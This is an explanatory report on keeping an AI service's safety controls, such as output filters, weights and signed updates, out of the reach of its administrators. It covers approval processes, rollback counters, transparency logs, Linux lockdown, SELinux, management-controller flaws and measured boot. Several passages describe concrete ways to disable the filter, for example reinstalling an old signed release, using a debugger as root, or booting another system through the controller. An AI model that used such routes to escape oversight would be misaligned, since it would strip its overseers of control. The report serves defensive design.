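If two approvers behaved like these testers, independently, both would approve a dangerous request about 75% of the time (0.864²). A 0.01 chance of compromise hardly matters by comparison. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little at stake, so engineers guarding a live service would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Approvers seem to pay more attention when requests are less frequent and more substantial.

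Most software updates are approved through code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change (a pull request) before it takes effect. With AI, the number of changes has grown faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is reassuring about ordinary bugs but less so about quietly weakened safeguards.

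Other counts depend on what the researchers measured. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, and visible human participation in 16%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Longer changes could account for part of that fall, because the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate.

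More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects that accept all agent-written changes without review has steadily fallen. Projects that skip reviews skip them more often for tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests they consider the risk. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote code with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

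A reviewer who reads the request may still feel unable to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of an engineer whose manager is asking, or whose senior colleague is standing at their desk. They consider a multi-party system of little value unless people can say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a sample of approvals.

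### Breaking the glass

A faulty update might make the approval system refuse everyone, including the people who could repair it. Emergency ("break-glass") access therefore has to work without that system, which makes it one of the most dangerous permissions in the company.

Emergency access follows the same steps as temporary access, but most of the checking happens at the end. An engineer declares an emergency and gives an incident number. A simple, separate mechanism checks that the engineer belongs to a small emergency group. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit this group to the team that keeps the service running and, for some systems, also require its members to go to a particular locked room. The mechanism then grants broad access and immediately alerts other people. The access should end after a fixed time, and the engineer should not be able to alter the log.

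Nobody approves emergency access beforehand, so someone has to review it afterwards. At Google, teammates do most of this review, because they know enough about the work to notice a colleague repeatedly opening something irrelevant. A central group looks for intruders, because an attacker moving between teams may leave only one or two odd entries in each team's records. Barrett and colleagues warn that unless the culture takes these audits seriously, they can become "rubber stamps" and emergency access can become a habit. They also recommend testing emergency access regularly, since a team that first tries it during an outage may find that it doesn't work.

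An AI service can limit the damage from emergency access by setting different approval rules for different actions. One engineer acting alone could be allowed to stop the service or make its filter stricter, while weakening the filter would still require two people. A false alarm would then disrupt service for some hours, and very few emergencies require a weaker filter within minutes.

### The power to replace the software

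An operator who has lost the shell, the debug port and control of the filter can regain all three by installing different software. The previous section called an interface safe if every permitted call takes good states to good states. An update can change the calls themselves, so checking the existing ones doesn't show what will be possible afterwards. The Bybit thieves exploited this with a transaction, approved by the signers, that replaced the wallet's code. As BlockSec explains, new code that omits the signature check removes the need for later approvals.

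A developer could give up the power to update software by making it impossible to change. That can be sensible for a small piece of code in a chip, but a whole AI service would then keep every flaw discovered later. So someone keeps the power to update the service even after all other administrative powers have been removed.

Digital signatures let the developer decide who can approve an update. The developer computes a hash of the new release and signs the hash with a private key. Each server holds the matching public key and rejects any release whose signature doesn't match. The server's administrator can then install only releases that the key's holders have signed, and the servers can be set to require signatures from two people. The servers have to enforce the signature requirement themselves, because a review process that exists only as company policy can be bypassed, as xAI's was when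 an employee changed Grok's instructions.

A signature shows who approved a file but not what it contains. Reviewers read source code, but servers run the binary file that a build machine produces from it, and an intruder on that machine could insert something no reviewer saw. Reproducible builds let others check for such tampering. The developer removes everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and file order, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If several independent parties get files with the same hash, an intruder could have altered them only by subverting all the parties' machines or the tools they share. The method works poorly for model weights, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and small differences in the order of arithmetic usually change the result.

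### Old versions with valid signatures

Software signatures do not normally expire. Suppose release 13 of an inference server accepts "not a number" as a filter threshold, which switches the filter off, and release 14 fixes the flaw. Release 13 still has the developer's genuine signature, so an operator who wants the filter off can reinstall it and use the old flaw.

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. Each release carries a security number, and the server refuses any release whose security number is below its counter. If releases 12 and 13 carry the number 3, and releases 14 and 15 carry 4, a server whose counter is at 4 can go back from 15 to 14 but not to 13. Developers keep the security number separate from the release number because returning to an earlier release is the normal remedy for a faulty one. They should raise the counter only after the new release has proved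 reliable, or a bad update could leave servers with no working release they are allowed to run.

The counter needs to be in hardware that the operator can't reset. If it is an ordinary file, the operator can restore last month's copy of the disk and get the old counter along with the old software.

Weights and system prompts need the same protection. Signing every saved version of the weights, as Banerjee and Aarne advise, makes tampering evident, but some of those versions may date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and their signatures would still be valid. A server therefore needs a signed statement that a particular version is approved for public use, and a counter that lets it reject approvals the developer has since replaced.

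### Logs that make updates public

Even with all these checks, the holders of the signing key could secretly make a special release for one customer's server. An append-only transparency log makes this hard to hide. The log is a public list of releases, built so that outsiders can detect any later change to an entry. Servers reject any release without proof that it is on the list.

The log is a hash tree. With eight releases, the log's keeper computes a hash of each, *h*₁ to *h*₈, then hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ is the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. The keeper repeats this with the results until a single root hash remains, then signs and publishes the root. Changing any release would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

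An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. A server about to install release 3 computes *h*₃ from the file, and the keeper supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The server combines *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₋₄, and combines that with *h*₅₋₈. If the result equals the published root, release 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

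A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Someone who saved the root when the log had four entries holds *h*₁₋₄. The keeper supplies *h*₅₋₈, and combining the two should give the current root. If the keeper had since altered or deleted release 3, the result would not match the current root. Proofs for logs of other sizes need a few more hashes but work the same way.

A dishonest keeper could maintain two trees, showing the victim one that contains the secret release and everyone else one that doesn't. Each tree would pass both tests. People can catch this by comparing the roots they received, or servers can require roots that independent witnesses have also signed.

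The log's keeper can still add a harmful release like any other, and a server will install it if the signature and proof are valid. But the release leaves a permanent public entry, so the holders of the signing key can't keep it secret or later deny it. This deters them only if they expect someone to check the log. The entry may be just a hash, so outsiders also need the software itself, which Apple provides for its AI servers, and preferably a reproducible build to connect it to readable source code. A compulsory delay between the log entry and installation would give outsiders time to object, but it would delay urgent security fixes by the same amount.

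## How can an operating system restrict its own root user?

A server can reject unsigned updates only as long as nobody rewrites the code that checks the signatures. On an ordinary machine, root can rewrite it, because root can usually take control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel enforces the machine's permissions, so whoever controls it can ignore them.

The processor does separate root from the kernel to some extent. It runs every program, including root's, in a restricted mode without access to the kernel's memory. But Matthew Garrett, who worked for seven years on restricting root in Linux and blogs as mjg59, wrote in 2020 that this boundary had historically been very porous. Root has four main ways through it:

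- Root can load a module, a piece of code (usually a driver) that joins the running kernel and has all its powers.
- Root can open `/dev/mem`, a special file through which a program can read and write the machine's physical memory.
- Root can use a feature called kexec to start a different kernel without going through the firmware.
- Root can program a device, such as a network card, to write to memory. Many devices do this without involving the processor, so the limits on programs don't apply to them.

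Any one of these routes is enough to take over the kernel, so restricting root means closing all of them, along with several more obscure ones.

### Levels that root can only raise

The BSD family of operating systems (FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD) restricts root with a number in the kernel called the securelevel. Root can raise it at any time but can't lower it while the system is running normally. According to OpenBSD's *securelevel*, only `init`, the first program the kernel starts, may lower it. FreeBSD lets no process lower it, according to the copy of its manual in CheriBSD's *security*.

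| Level | When it applies | What root can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Startup and repair | Very little |
| 1 | Normal running | Write to `/dev/mem`; write directly to disks in use; remove a file's "immutable" or "append-only" flag; load modules (FreeBSD and NetBSD) |
| 2 | When an administrator chooses it | Write directly to any disk; set the clock back; change firewall rules (level 3 on FreeBSD) |

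The file flags could protect an AI service's safety-relevant state. Before raising the level to 1, its engineers could mark the weights and the output filter immutable and the log append-only. Root could then add entries to the log but not delete any. Without the ban on writing directly to disks, root could bypass these flags by editing the part of the disk that holds a protected file. Root could still stop the service and start a different model from another directory.

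The weak point is startup, when the level is still 0. Root could edit a startup script, restart the machine, and have the script make the forbidden change before the level rises. Efrat's *secmodel_securelevel* (2019), part of NetBSD's manual, therefore tells administrators to protect every program, script and configuration file that runs before the level rises, including the kernel itself. According to FreeBSD's manual, that much protection may be "overdoing it" and makes upgrades much harder. It can also make an intrusion harder to detect, since one of the best ways to detect intruders is to look for changed files.

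### What Linux lockdown blocks

Linux gained a similar feature, called lockdown, in version 5.4. Its integrity mode is meant to stop root from changing the kernel, and its stricter confidentiality mode adds limits on reading the kernel's memory. The source code by David Howells lets root switch from integrity mode to confidentiality mode but never back. An older version of the code lists 16 restrictions for integrity mode and six more for confidentiality mode. The table lists the main ones, with explanations from Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*.

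| What lockdown blocks | What root could otherwise do | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/mem` and similar files | Read and write memory directly | Integrity |
| Unsigned modules | Add code to the running kernel | Integrity |
| Starting an unsigned kernel with kexec | Replace the whole kernel | Integrity |
| Raw access to devices and their memory | Make a device overwrite the kernel | Integrity |
| Writes to model-specific registers | Change the processor's own settings, including the address where the kernel takes over from a program | Integrity |
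| New ACPI tables (the firmware's description of the hardware) | Get the kernel to follow hostile instructions hidden in a table | Integrity |
| Unencrypted hibernation | Alter the copy of memory on disk before the machine wakes | Integrity |
| `debugfs`, a set of files for debugging | Configure and control hardware | Integrity |
| `/proc/kcore`, kernel probes, tracing and some profiling | Read secrets in kernel memory, such as signing keys | Confidentiality |

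Lockdown accepts any module with a valid signature, so its strength depends on who holds the signing keys. AI servers often need a separately built accelerator driver, which must be signed. If the private key is on the same machine so that updates can sign drivers automatically, root can use the key to sign a hostile module.

Linux has no good way to mark which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so confidentiality mode blocks access to all of it. This disables many of the tools that engineers use to find out why a server is slow. Garrett thought this drawback too serious for general use and recommended that distributions (packaged versions of Linux) enable only integrity mode.

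Integrity mode has drawbacks too. It blocks hibernation, which saves memory to disk and restores it later, because restoring memory in effect replaces the running kernel and Linux can't yet verify the saved copy. In July 2026 a developer proposed letting users permit hibernation when something else protects the disk, then withdrew the proposal. Bouchinet (2026), in *[PATCH] PM* replied that the block is necessary because root is one of the attackers lockdown is meant to stop. A draft method for verifying the saved copy dates from 2021 but remains unfinished, and a speaker at the Linux Security Summit (2026) took up the same problem. Servers rarely hibernate, so this matters less for AI services than for laptops.

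Lockdown may also be off without anyone noticing. Bouchinet (2026), in *[PATCH] man/man7/kernel_lockdown.7*, confirmed that the standard kernel has never switched it on automatically with secure boot, in which firmware starts only signed software, although some users assume it does. Fedora and some other distributions add this link with their own patches, which can fail. sergeh (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] Secure Boot lock down*, quotes a 2025 message by Bouchinet that gives the example of CVE-2025-1272, a flaw that left lockdown off in some Fedora kernels without any warning. Operators can check the current mode by reading the file `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown`.

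### A register allow-list, bit by bit

Lockdown blocks all ordinary writes to model-specific registers, which hold a processor's settings and counters. Some of these settings only affect power use, and researchers on shared supercomputers have good reasons to adjust them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, maintains a driver called msr-safe that instead gives users access to only chosen bits of the registers on an allow-list.

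Each entry on the list pairs a register with a mask, a row of bits in which 1 means "writable". Under the rules in the project's documentation, *msr_safe*, a user can read any register on the list but can write to one only if its mask has at least one writable bit. When a user asks to write a value, the driver computes

new = (old AND NOT mask) OR (request AND mask).

Real registers have 64 bits, but eight are enough to show how this works:

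| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| Old | 10110010 |
| Mask | 00001111 |
| Request | 11110101 |
| Old AND NOT mask | 10110000 |
| Request AND mask | 00000101 |
| New | 10110101 |

The last four bits come from the request and the first four from the old value. The user also asked to change the second bit from 0 to 1, but the mask protects it. No sequence of requests through the driver can change a protected bit, so this interface passes the test from the section on administrative interfaces.

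The driver's code (*msr_entry.c*, by Anvin and later contributors at Livermore) confirms the formula. The driver refuses any register that isn't on the list. For a listed register, it reads the old value, combines it with the request and writes the result. It reports success even when it has ignored part of the request, so a user may not realise that a change didn't take effect. It also doesn't hold a lock between the read and the write, so if the kernel changes a protected bit in that interval, the driver overwrites the change with the old value. Two simultaneous requests could defeat the limit on the filter threshold in a similar way.

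Livermore designed msr-safe for users without root, and it restricts root much less, since root can normally edit the allow-list. The driver's code also doesn't check whether lockdown is on, so a company that signs msr-safe for use on a locked-down machine lets root write to registers again. Parnell (2019), in *[PATCH] Kernel Lockdown*, suggested connecting the list to lockdown. The list would have to be part of the signed code to restrict root.

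Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, which takes detailed knowledge of each processor. The first list for AMD processors came only with LLNL's *msrsafe 1.7.0* (2023). In a discussion of which register writes Linux should allow, the kernel developer Borislav Petkov proposed treating a write as fairly safe if it only gives a hint that the hardware may ignore. He expected that definition to change over time.

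### Plundervolt and the voltage setting

Many laptop owners lower their processor's voltage slightly to save power and reduce heat, and on some Intel processors root could do this through a model-specific register. In December 2019 researchers from Birmingham, Graz and Leuven published Plundervolt, an attack that used this setting against SGX. This Intel feature lets a program store secrets in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and protects even from root.

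A processor given too little voltage can make arithmetic mistakes without crashing. The researchers caused such mistakes while an enclave was encrypting data, then worked out its secret keys from the faulty results without having to read the enclave's memory. SGX's designers had protected that memory from root, but they assumed the processor would calculate correctly and left root in control of its voltage.

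Intel released firmware and processor updates that lock the voltage at its default. Attestation then lets a remote customer check that a machine has the fix before trusting an enclave on it. The updates also stopped owners who had been lowering the voltage for good reasons. Lockdown has the same effect, as a reader of Garrett's post complained.

A mask alone would have been a poor defence, because it limits which bits a user can change but can't represent every safe range. Suppose four bits set how far to lower the voltage, and steps 0 to 10 are safe but 11 to 15 are not. A mask that lets the user change all four bits permits the dangerous steps, while one that keeps the highest bit at 0 also blocks safe steps 8 to 10. The driver would need a numerical limit, like the bounds on the filter threshold.

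### Different rules for different root programs

Securelevels and lockdown apply the same limits to everything that runs as root. Mandatory access control can set different limits for each program. The best-known version on Linux is SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000. It puts a label on every process and file, and its policy is an allow-list of what processes with one label may do to things with another. The kernel checks this policy in addition to ordinary permissions. A policy for an inference server might include the rule

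`allow inference_t weights_t:file { open read };`

which lets programs labelled `inference_t` read files labelled `weights_t`. If no rule gives the same access to `support_t`, a support engineer's shell with that label can't read the weights, even when it runs as root.

But somebody has to be able to change the SELinux policy. As a commenter on Garrett's post pointed out, an intruder who gets root with the label `unconfined_t`, which SELinux hardly restricts, can rewrite the policy and the labels on files. A setting called `secure_mode_policyload` blocks policy changes until the machine restarts. Lockdown also helps protect SELinux, because root could otherwise alter the kernel and remove the code that checks the policy.

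On Linux and BSD, the kernel enforces all these limits, so an attacker who takes over the kernel escapes them. Windows can enforce some limits from below the kernel. If the machine's owner enables virtualization-based security, a hypervisor runs the ordinary Windows kernel alongside a small secure kernel, whose memory the ordinary one can't reach. The hypervisor lets the processor run a driver's code only after the secure kernel has checked the driver's signature. It also keeps kernel memory from being writable and executable at once. Even an administrator who has taken over the ordinary kernel therefore can't add new code to it.

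Even with this protection, an attacker can still change the kernel's data or load a signed driver with a known flaw. In 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that an administrator could use Windows' own update system to reinstall old versions of the hypervisor and the secure kernel, along with their old flaws. Microsoft had signed those versions, so this was the rollback problem from the previous section.

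### Root on an inference server

Suppose the inference server from earlier sections runs Linux with lockdown in integrity mode, and one of its administrators wants to disable the output filter. Lockdown stops them from loading an unsigned module that hides the change. It also stops them from overwriting the filter's threshold through `/dev/mem` or with BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel.

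Without any of these methods, root can by default attach an ordinary debugger to the filter and change the threshold in its memory. Root can read the prompts and any weights in the model process's memory the same way, or copy the weights from disk. Root can also still replace the filter program and restart the service. Lockdown allows all of this because none of it changes the kernel.

Another reader asked Garrett what use an unaltered kernel is if an attacker can still change the programs running on it. On this server, lockdown alone would do little for the filter, but it would protect the kernel, which enforces other rules such as an SELinux policy. That policy could forbid support staff to debug the model or the filter, write to either one's files, start other programs under the `inference_t` label, or load a new policy. Engineers would have to write and test it carefully, since a single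 overlooked permission could reopen one of these routes. It also wouldn't stop someone who controls a hypervisor underneath the server.

### Kernel bugs and restarts

A flaw in the kernel can remove all these limits at once. Xen Project's *Linux privcmd driver can circumvent kernel lockdown* (2026), published in March, described one in the driver Linux uses to communicate with the Xen hypervisor. Root could use the driver to alter the tables that control access to memory, and so let an ordinary program write to the kernel. A month later, Xen Project's *Linux kernel double free in Xen privcmd driver* (2026) described a second way to bypass lockdown through the same driver.

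Only root can exploit the second flaw. On a machine without lockdown it would hardly matter, because root can take over the kernel anyway. Once a system restricts root, every kernel bug that only root can trigger becomes a possible way around the restrictions, and developers have traditionally had less reason to look for such bugs. Accelerator drivers on AI servers add more code that could contain them.

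Restarting the machine can also undo the limits. The securelevel returns to 0, and any lockdown mode that an administrator switched on by hand turns off, as one of Garrett's readers found. Distributors can build a kernel that starts in integrity mode, but root may still be able to change the startup settings. Leaving lockdown out of the `lsm=` setting, which lists the security features to load, disables it unless the kernel's builder chose an option that loads it regardless.

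The limits on root last only if the machine's firmware blocks an altered kernel or altered settings at startup. Forbidding root to restart the machine wouldn't remove the need for this check, because installing a new kernel normally requires a restart. On many servers, root can also replace the firmware.

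## How is firmware kept out of an administrator's reach?

An AI server runs several kinds of firmware that its operating system can't fully supervise. The motherboard's firmware, usually called UEFI or BIOS, sets up the processor and memory, then starts the operating system. It sits in a flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. The management controller has its own processor, memory and flash chip, and often runs its own copy of Linux. Accelerators, network cards and power supplies also have firmware.

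### What a management controller can do

One login to a management controller gives access to the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its text console, its power switch, its firmware updater, and a virtual USB drive from which the server can start (Moore, 2026, *Lights Out*). A remote technician can use these to recover a failed server, but also to take over a working one. To do so, the technician attaches a disk image with a different operating system, tells the server to start from it, and restarts the machine. The new system has none of the old one's lockdown settings or SELinux policy. If the disks are unencrypted, it can read the weights and rewrite the output filter.

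NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers rely on management controllers, and its researchers attacked a widely used version of the controllers' firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits. After taking over a controller, the researchers used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's startup settings and get a shell on the server without a password. They also found that the controller could write directly to the flash chip that holds the motherboard's firmware and settings, and they used this access to turn off secure boot.

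Root on the server can often control the management controller too, because many servers have an internal channel to the controller that needs no password. Moore reports that root can use this channel to add controller accounts, change their passwords and install controller firmware. OpenBMC, which is open-source controller software, includes an allow-list for the channel, but it is off by default.

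Malware in a controller can also survive an ordinary clean-up, because reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk doesn't touch the controller's flash chip. Moore describes iLOBleed, malware found in HPE controllers in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. Companies that rent out whole servers give each customer root access. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that one customer could leave malicious controller firmware behind for the next, as its *A Historic First* recalls. Some rental companies now disable the internal channel.

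### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

More than a dozen server manufacturers use MegaRAC, controller software from the company AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC's Redfish interface, the web API that staff use to manage controllers. MegaRAC accepted some requests without a password if a label marked them as coming from the server itself, and the sender could forge that label.

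An attacker on the network could therefore create an administrator account and control the server remotely. Eclypsium warns that the attacker could also install malware, alter firmware, damage the hardware with excess voltage, or make the server restart endlessly. It rated the flaw 10.0, the highest severity, for controllers exposed to the internet, and 9.4 or 9.6 (depending on the version of the scale) for those reachable only from a neighbouring network. The products it confirmed as vulnerable include the HPE Cray XD670, a server for training large language models, according to CISO2CISO.

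CISA (2025), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Eclypsium says it was the first management controller flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

Fixes reached customers slowly because AMI sent its patch to the manufacturers, and each had to build and release its own update. HPE published a bulletin on 20 March, and ASUS later released fixes for four motherboards, according to TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) listed corrected versions on 25 April. Data centres then had to take servers out of service to install the updates.

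Nearly four months after the disclosure, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices exposed to the internet that seemed to run MegaRAC. Censys couldn't tell which versions they ran, so it couldn't determine how many lacked the fix.

Patching can't remove every weakness. An older management protocol, IPMI, requires a controller to send a hash derived from the account's password before the user has logged in. An attacker can then guess passwords offline, without triggering any limit on failed logins. The problem has been public since 2013. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found 36,872 controllers running IPMI on the internet, and that about two thirds of them gave out these hashes. Moore's separate scan found about 24,000 controllers that did so.

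Moore also reports 123 new findings, mostly flaws that require a valid login to exploit. Counting those that don't, he estimates that the share of internet-facing management devices that are trivial to attack without a password rises from 2% to about 23%. Outsiders can't yet check much of this, because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* leaves out technical details while the manufacturers prepare fixes. Moore heads runZero, which sells software for finding vulnerable devices.

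### Advice from the NSA and CISA

CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published joint guidance on hardening management controllers two years before the MegaRAC flaw reached CISA's list. As Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* recounts, the agencies advise administrators to:

- replace factory passwords and give each administrator a separate account;
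- put controllers on their own virtual network, limit which machines can connect to them, and limit or block internet access;
- check for firmware updates every month or quarter;
- regularly inspect the controller's firmware for unexpected changes;
- maintain unused controllers as if someone might one day switch them on.

Organisations still neglect some basic steps, such as changing factory passwords. Moore tested 7,816 controllers of one HPE generation and found 669 with their factory password. The true number may be higher, because he searched only for eight-digit passwords.

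A separate network is also easy to get wrong. Some controllers share the server's network port, so firewall rules written for the server apply to the controller too. On several makes, an administrator can switch a controller from its own port to the shared one with one command.

This advice mostly helps against outsiders. A malicious administrator already has an account and access to the management network, so restricting them requires limits enforced in hardware and fewer commands available to them.

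### Write protection, signatures and locks

The simplest protection is a physical switch that stops all writes to the flash chip. No software can override it, but someone then has to visit the machine for every update. At ten minutes each, updating 10,000 servers would take almost 1,700 hours of work.

Most servers accept remote firmware updates that have a valid signature. *Asset* explains that the flash chip needs both a lock and an update program that checks signatures. Otherwise, an attacker could write directly to an unlocked chip or send a malicious update through a program that doesn't check signatures.

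Some firmware checks can be bypassed. Moore found one manufacturer whose firmware seemed to have only a checksum. A checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can recompute it. Another manufacturer's software read its verification key from a file that users could replace, so an attacker could substitute their own key.

Some settings have to change during startup and stay fixed afterwards. Hardware designers often protect these with a lock bit. The firmware writes the settings, for example which part of the flash chip to protect, and then sets the lock bit to 1. The hardware then blocks changes, even from the kernel, until the machine resets. A reset returns the bit to 0, but it also restarts the firmware, which sets the bit again before the operating system can run.

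The operating system delivers a legitimate update by leaving the signed file where the firmware will find it and restarting the machine. The firmware checks the signature, installs the update, and only then sets the lock.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved code from running. The motherboard's firmware checks the signature on the bootloader, a small program that loads the kernel, and the bootloader checks the kernel. If a signature is missing or invalid, startup stops. To prevent rollback, the firmware also needs a list of old versions to reject. NVIDIA's researchers showed that secure boot protects a system only as well as its own settings are protected.

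Measured boot doesn't refuse anything, but it records what ran. Before each stage starts the next, it computes a hash of the next stage's code, called a measurement, and sends it to a TPM, a small security chip. The TPM keeps the record in a register that starts at zero when the machine restarts. Software can't write a chosen value to this register. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the existing value:

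new register = hash(old register, measurement).

Suppose the firmware measures the bootloader as *A*, and the bootloader measures the kernel as *B*. The register first becomes hash(0, *A*), then hash(hash(0, *A*), *B*). As a toy example, let hash(*r*, *m*) be the remainder when 7*r* + *m* is divided by 101, and let *A* be 20 and *B* be 5.

| Measurements, in order | Register after the first | Register after the second |
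|---|---|---|
| Genuine bootloader (20), genuine kernel (5) | 20 | 44 |
| The same two in reverse order | 5 | 55 |
| Altered bootloader (30), genuine kernel (5) | 30 | 13 |

Order matters because the first result goes into the second calculation. If the TPM simply added the measurements, both orders would give 25.

The altered bootloader can report a false measurement of the kernel, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded that before the bootloader ran. To go undetected, it would have to submit a second measurement that changes the register from 30 to 44. This is easy with the toy hash, since 36 works (7 × 30 + 36 = 246, which leaves a remainder of 44). With SHA-256, a standard hash function, finding such a number by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

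The record only helps if something acts on it. The TPM can sign the register's value for attestation, or release a disk key only when the register has the expected value, so that an altered server can't decrypt the weights. Legitimate updates also change the value, so an updated server can lose access to its own disk if engineers forget to prepare for the new value.

The record may also leave out the management controller, which starts separately. The NSA and CISA warn that a machine with a TPM may still not measure the controller's firmware. They recommend running sensitive work on hardware that checks both the controller and the motherboard.

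### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) covers protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that still occur, and recovering securely. Write protection, locks and signed updates help prevent unauthorised changes, while checks at startup help detect them. *Signed Recovery* gives the example of Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the motherboard's firmware itself.

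Recovery is necessary because detection alone can make an attack worse. If a server refuses to start with damaged firmware and can't repair it, an attacker can disable the server by changing a single byte. The usual remedy is to keep a spare copy of the firmware, check its signature and restore it. The component that does this must not depend on the damaged firmware, or malware like iLOBleed could fake the repair. The spare copy must also be recent enough that restoring it doesn't bring back old flaws.

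AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* describes three grades of platform under the guidelines. A "protected" platform meets the rules on preventing changes but may be unable to repair itself. A "recoverable" one can detect and repair damage, and a "resilient" one meets all the rules. According to AMI, the protection rules also cover firmware in management controllers, network cards and graphics processors.

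### An allow-list for the management controller

The privilege levels built into IPMI are too broad for an untrusted operator. Moore examined the levels that manufacturers' firmware assigns to each command. On nearly all the products, users at the "operator" level could switch the server's power and choose its boot device. On most, users at the lowest level could open the text console. Individual devices may enforce stricter rules.

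Restarting a server, attaching a disk and choosing the startup device are all routine jobs, but someone who can do all three can run any operating system that secure boot accepts. If the same person can also turn off secure boot, nothing limits the choice. A data centre could divide the calls like this:

| Call | Who can make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read temperatures, power use and fault records | One technician | None beyond logging |
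| Restart one server | One technician | Start from the usual disk; limit how many servers restart at once |
| Start a repair system | Two people | Use a signed image from a fixed list; keep the keys to the weights unavailable |
| Open the remote screen or text console | Two people | Record the session; end it after an hour |
| Install firmware | Two people | Accept only signed, current versions; update a few servers first |
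| Add an account or change these rules | Two people | Alert the security team |
| Turn off secure boot or replace its keys | Two people, one of them at the machine | Press a switch on the board; erase the server's keys first |
| Write directly to flash or to the server's memory | Nobody | Refuse and log |

Staff need the first two calls every day, so a second approver would add delay for little benefit. The switch on the board stops a remote attacker with stolen passwords, and the second person stops a technician at the rack from acting alone. Visiting thousands of machines during an outage would be very slow, so requiring physical presence suits only calls that staff almost never need.

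A proxy like Google's Tool Proxy could enforce these rules, as long as the controllers refuse all other connections, including those over the internal channel that root can use.

### Who sets the lock?

A lock bit is 0 after every reset, and a program has to set it to 1. If the untrusted operator controls that program, they can leave the lock open and change the settings later. In an attack called Fabricked, the hardware worked as designed, but its designers had relied on untrusted firmware to perform a locking step, and the firmware skipped it.

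A lock also blocks writes only through the routes it covers. The controller that NVIDIA's researchers took over had its own route to the flash chip, so a lock on writes from the main processor wouldn't have stopped them.

The first program to run therefore has to be one that the operator can't replace. Manufacturers can build a small program permanently into the processor, along with a hash of the public key that the program should trust. This program checks the motherboard's firmware before running it, and the firmware then sets the locks. Some accelerators start their own firmware in a similar way. If the motherboard's firmware also adds the state of the locks to the measured boot record, a remote customer can withhold keys from a server with an open lock.

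These locks also prevent the server's owner from installing their own firmware, and may prevent them from replacing the trusted key if somebody steals the matching private key. The holder of that private key becomes the server's last remaining administrator. On a rented server, the cloud provider usually chooses the motherboard's firmware and runs the management controller, so a customer who distrusts the provider can't rely on either to set the locks.

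## How is a model protected from the administrator of its host machine?

AI developers often run their models on machines that somebody else controls, such as a cloud provider's servers or a customer's data centre. Because the host's administrator controls the hypervisor and the firmware, confidential virtual machines rely on the processor to protect the model's weights. The main commercial versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. With either, the developer still has to trust the processor and its manufacturer.

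### Encrypted memory and a table of owners

The processor creates a new key for each confidential virtual machine, or guest. A circuit in its memory controller encrypts the guest's data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). An administrator who dumps the memory gets only encrypted bytes. On AMD processors the encryption also varies with the memory address, according to *Heracles* (2025), so the same data produces different encrypted bytes at different addresses.

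Encryption doesn't stop the host from damaging data it can't read. The host could overwrite some of it, put back an older copy, or swap two blocks. SEV-SNP therefore adds a page-ownership table, which AMD calls the reverse map table. Processors handle memory in 4 KiB units called pages, and the table has an entry for every page that a guest might use. Each entry records the page's owner and the address at which the page should appear to that owner. A server with 64 GiB of memory would need about 16.8 million entries.

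| Physical page | Owner | Owner's address for the page |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | Host | None |
| 502 | Guest A | 7 |
| 503 | Guest A | 8 |
| 504 | Guest B | 7 |

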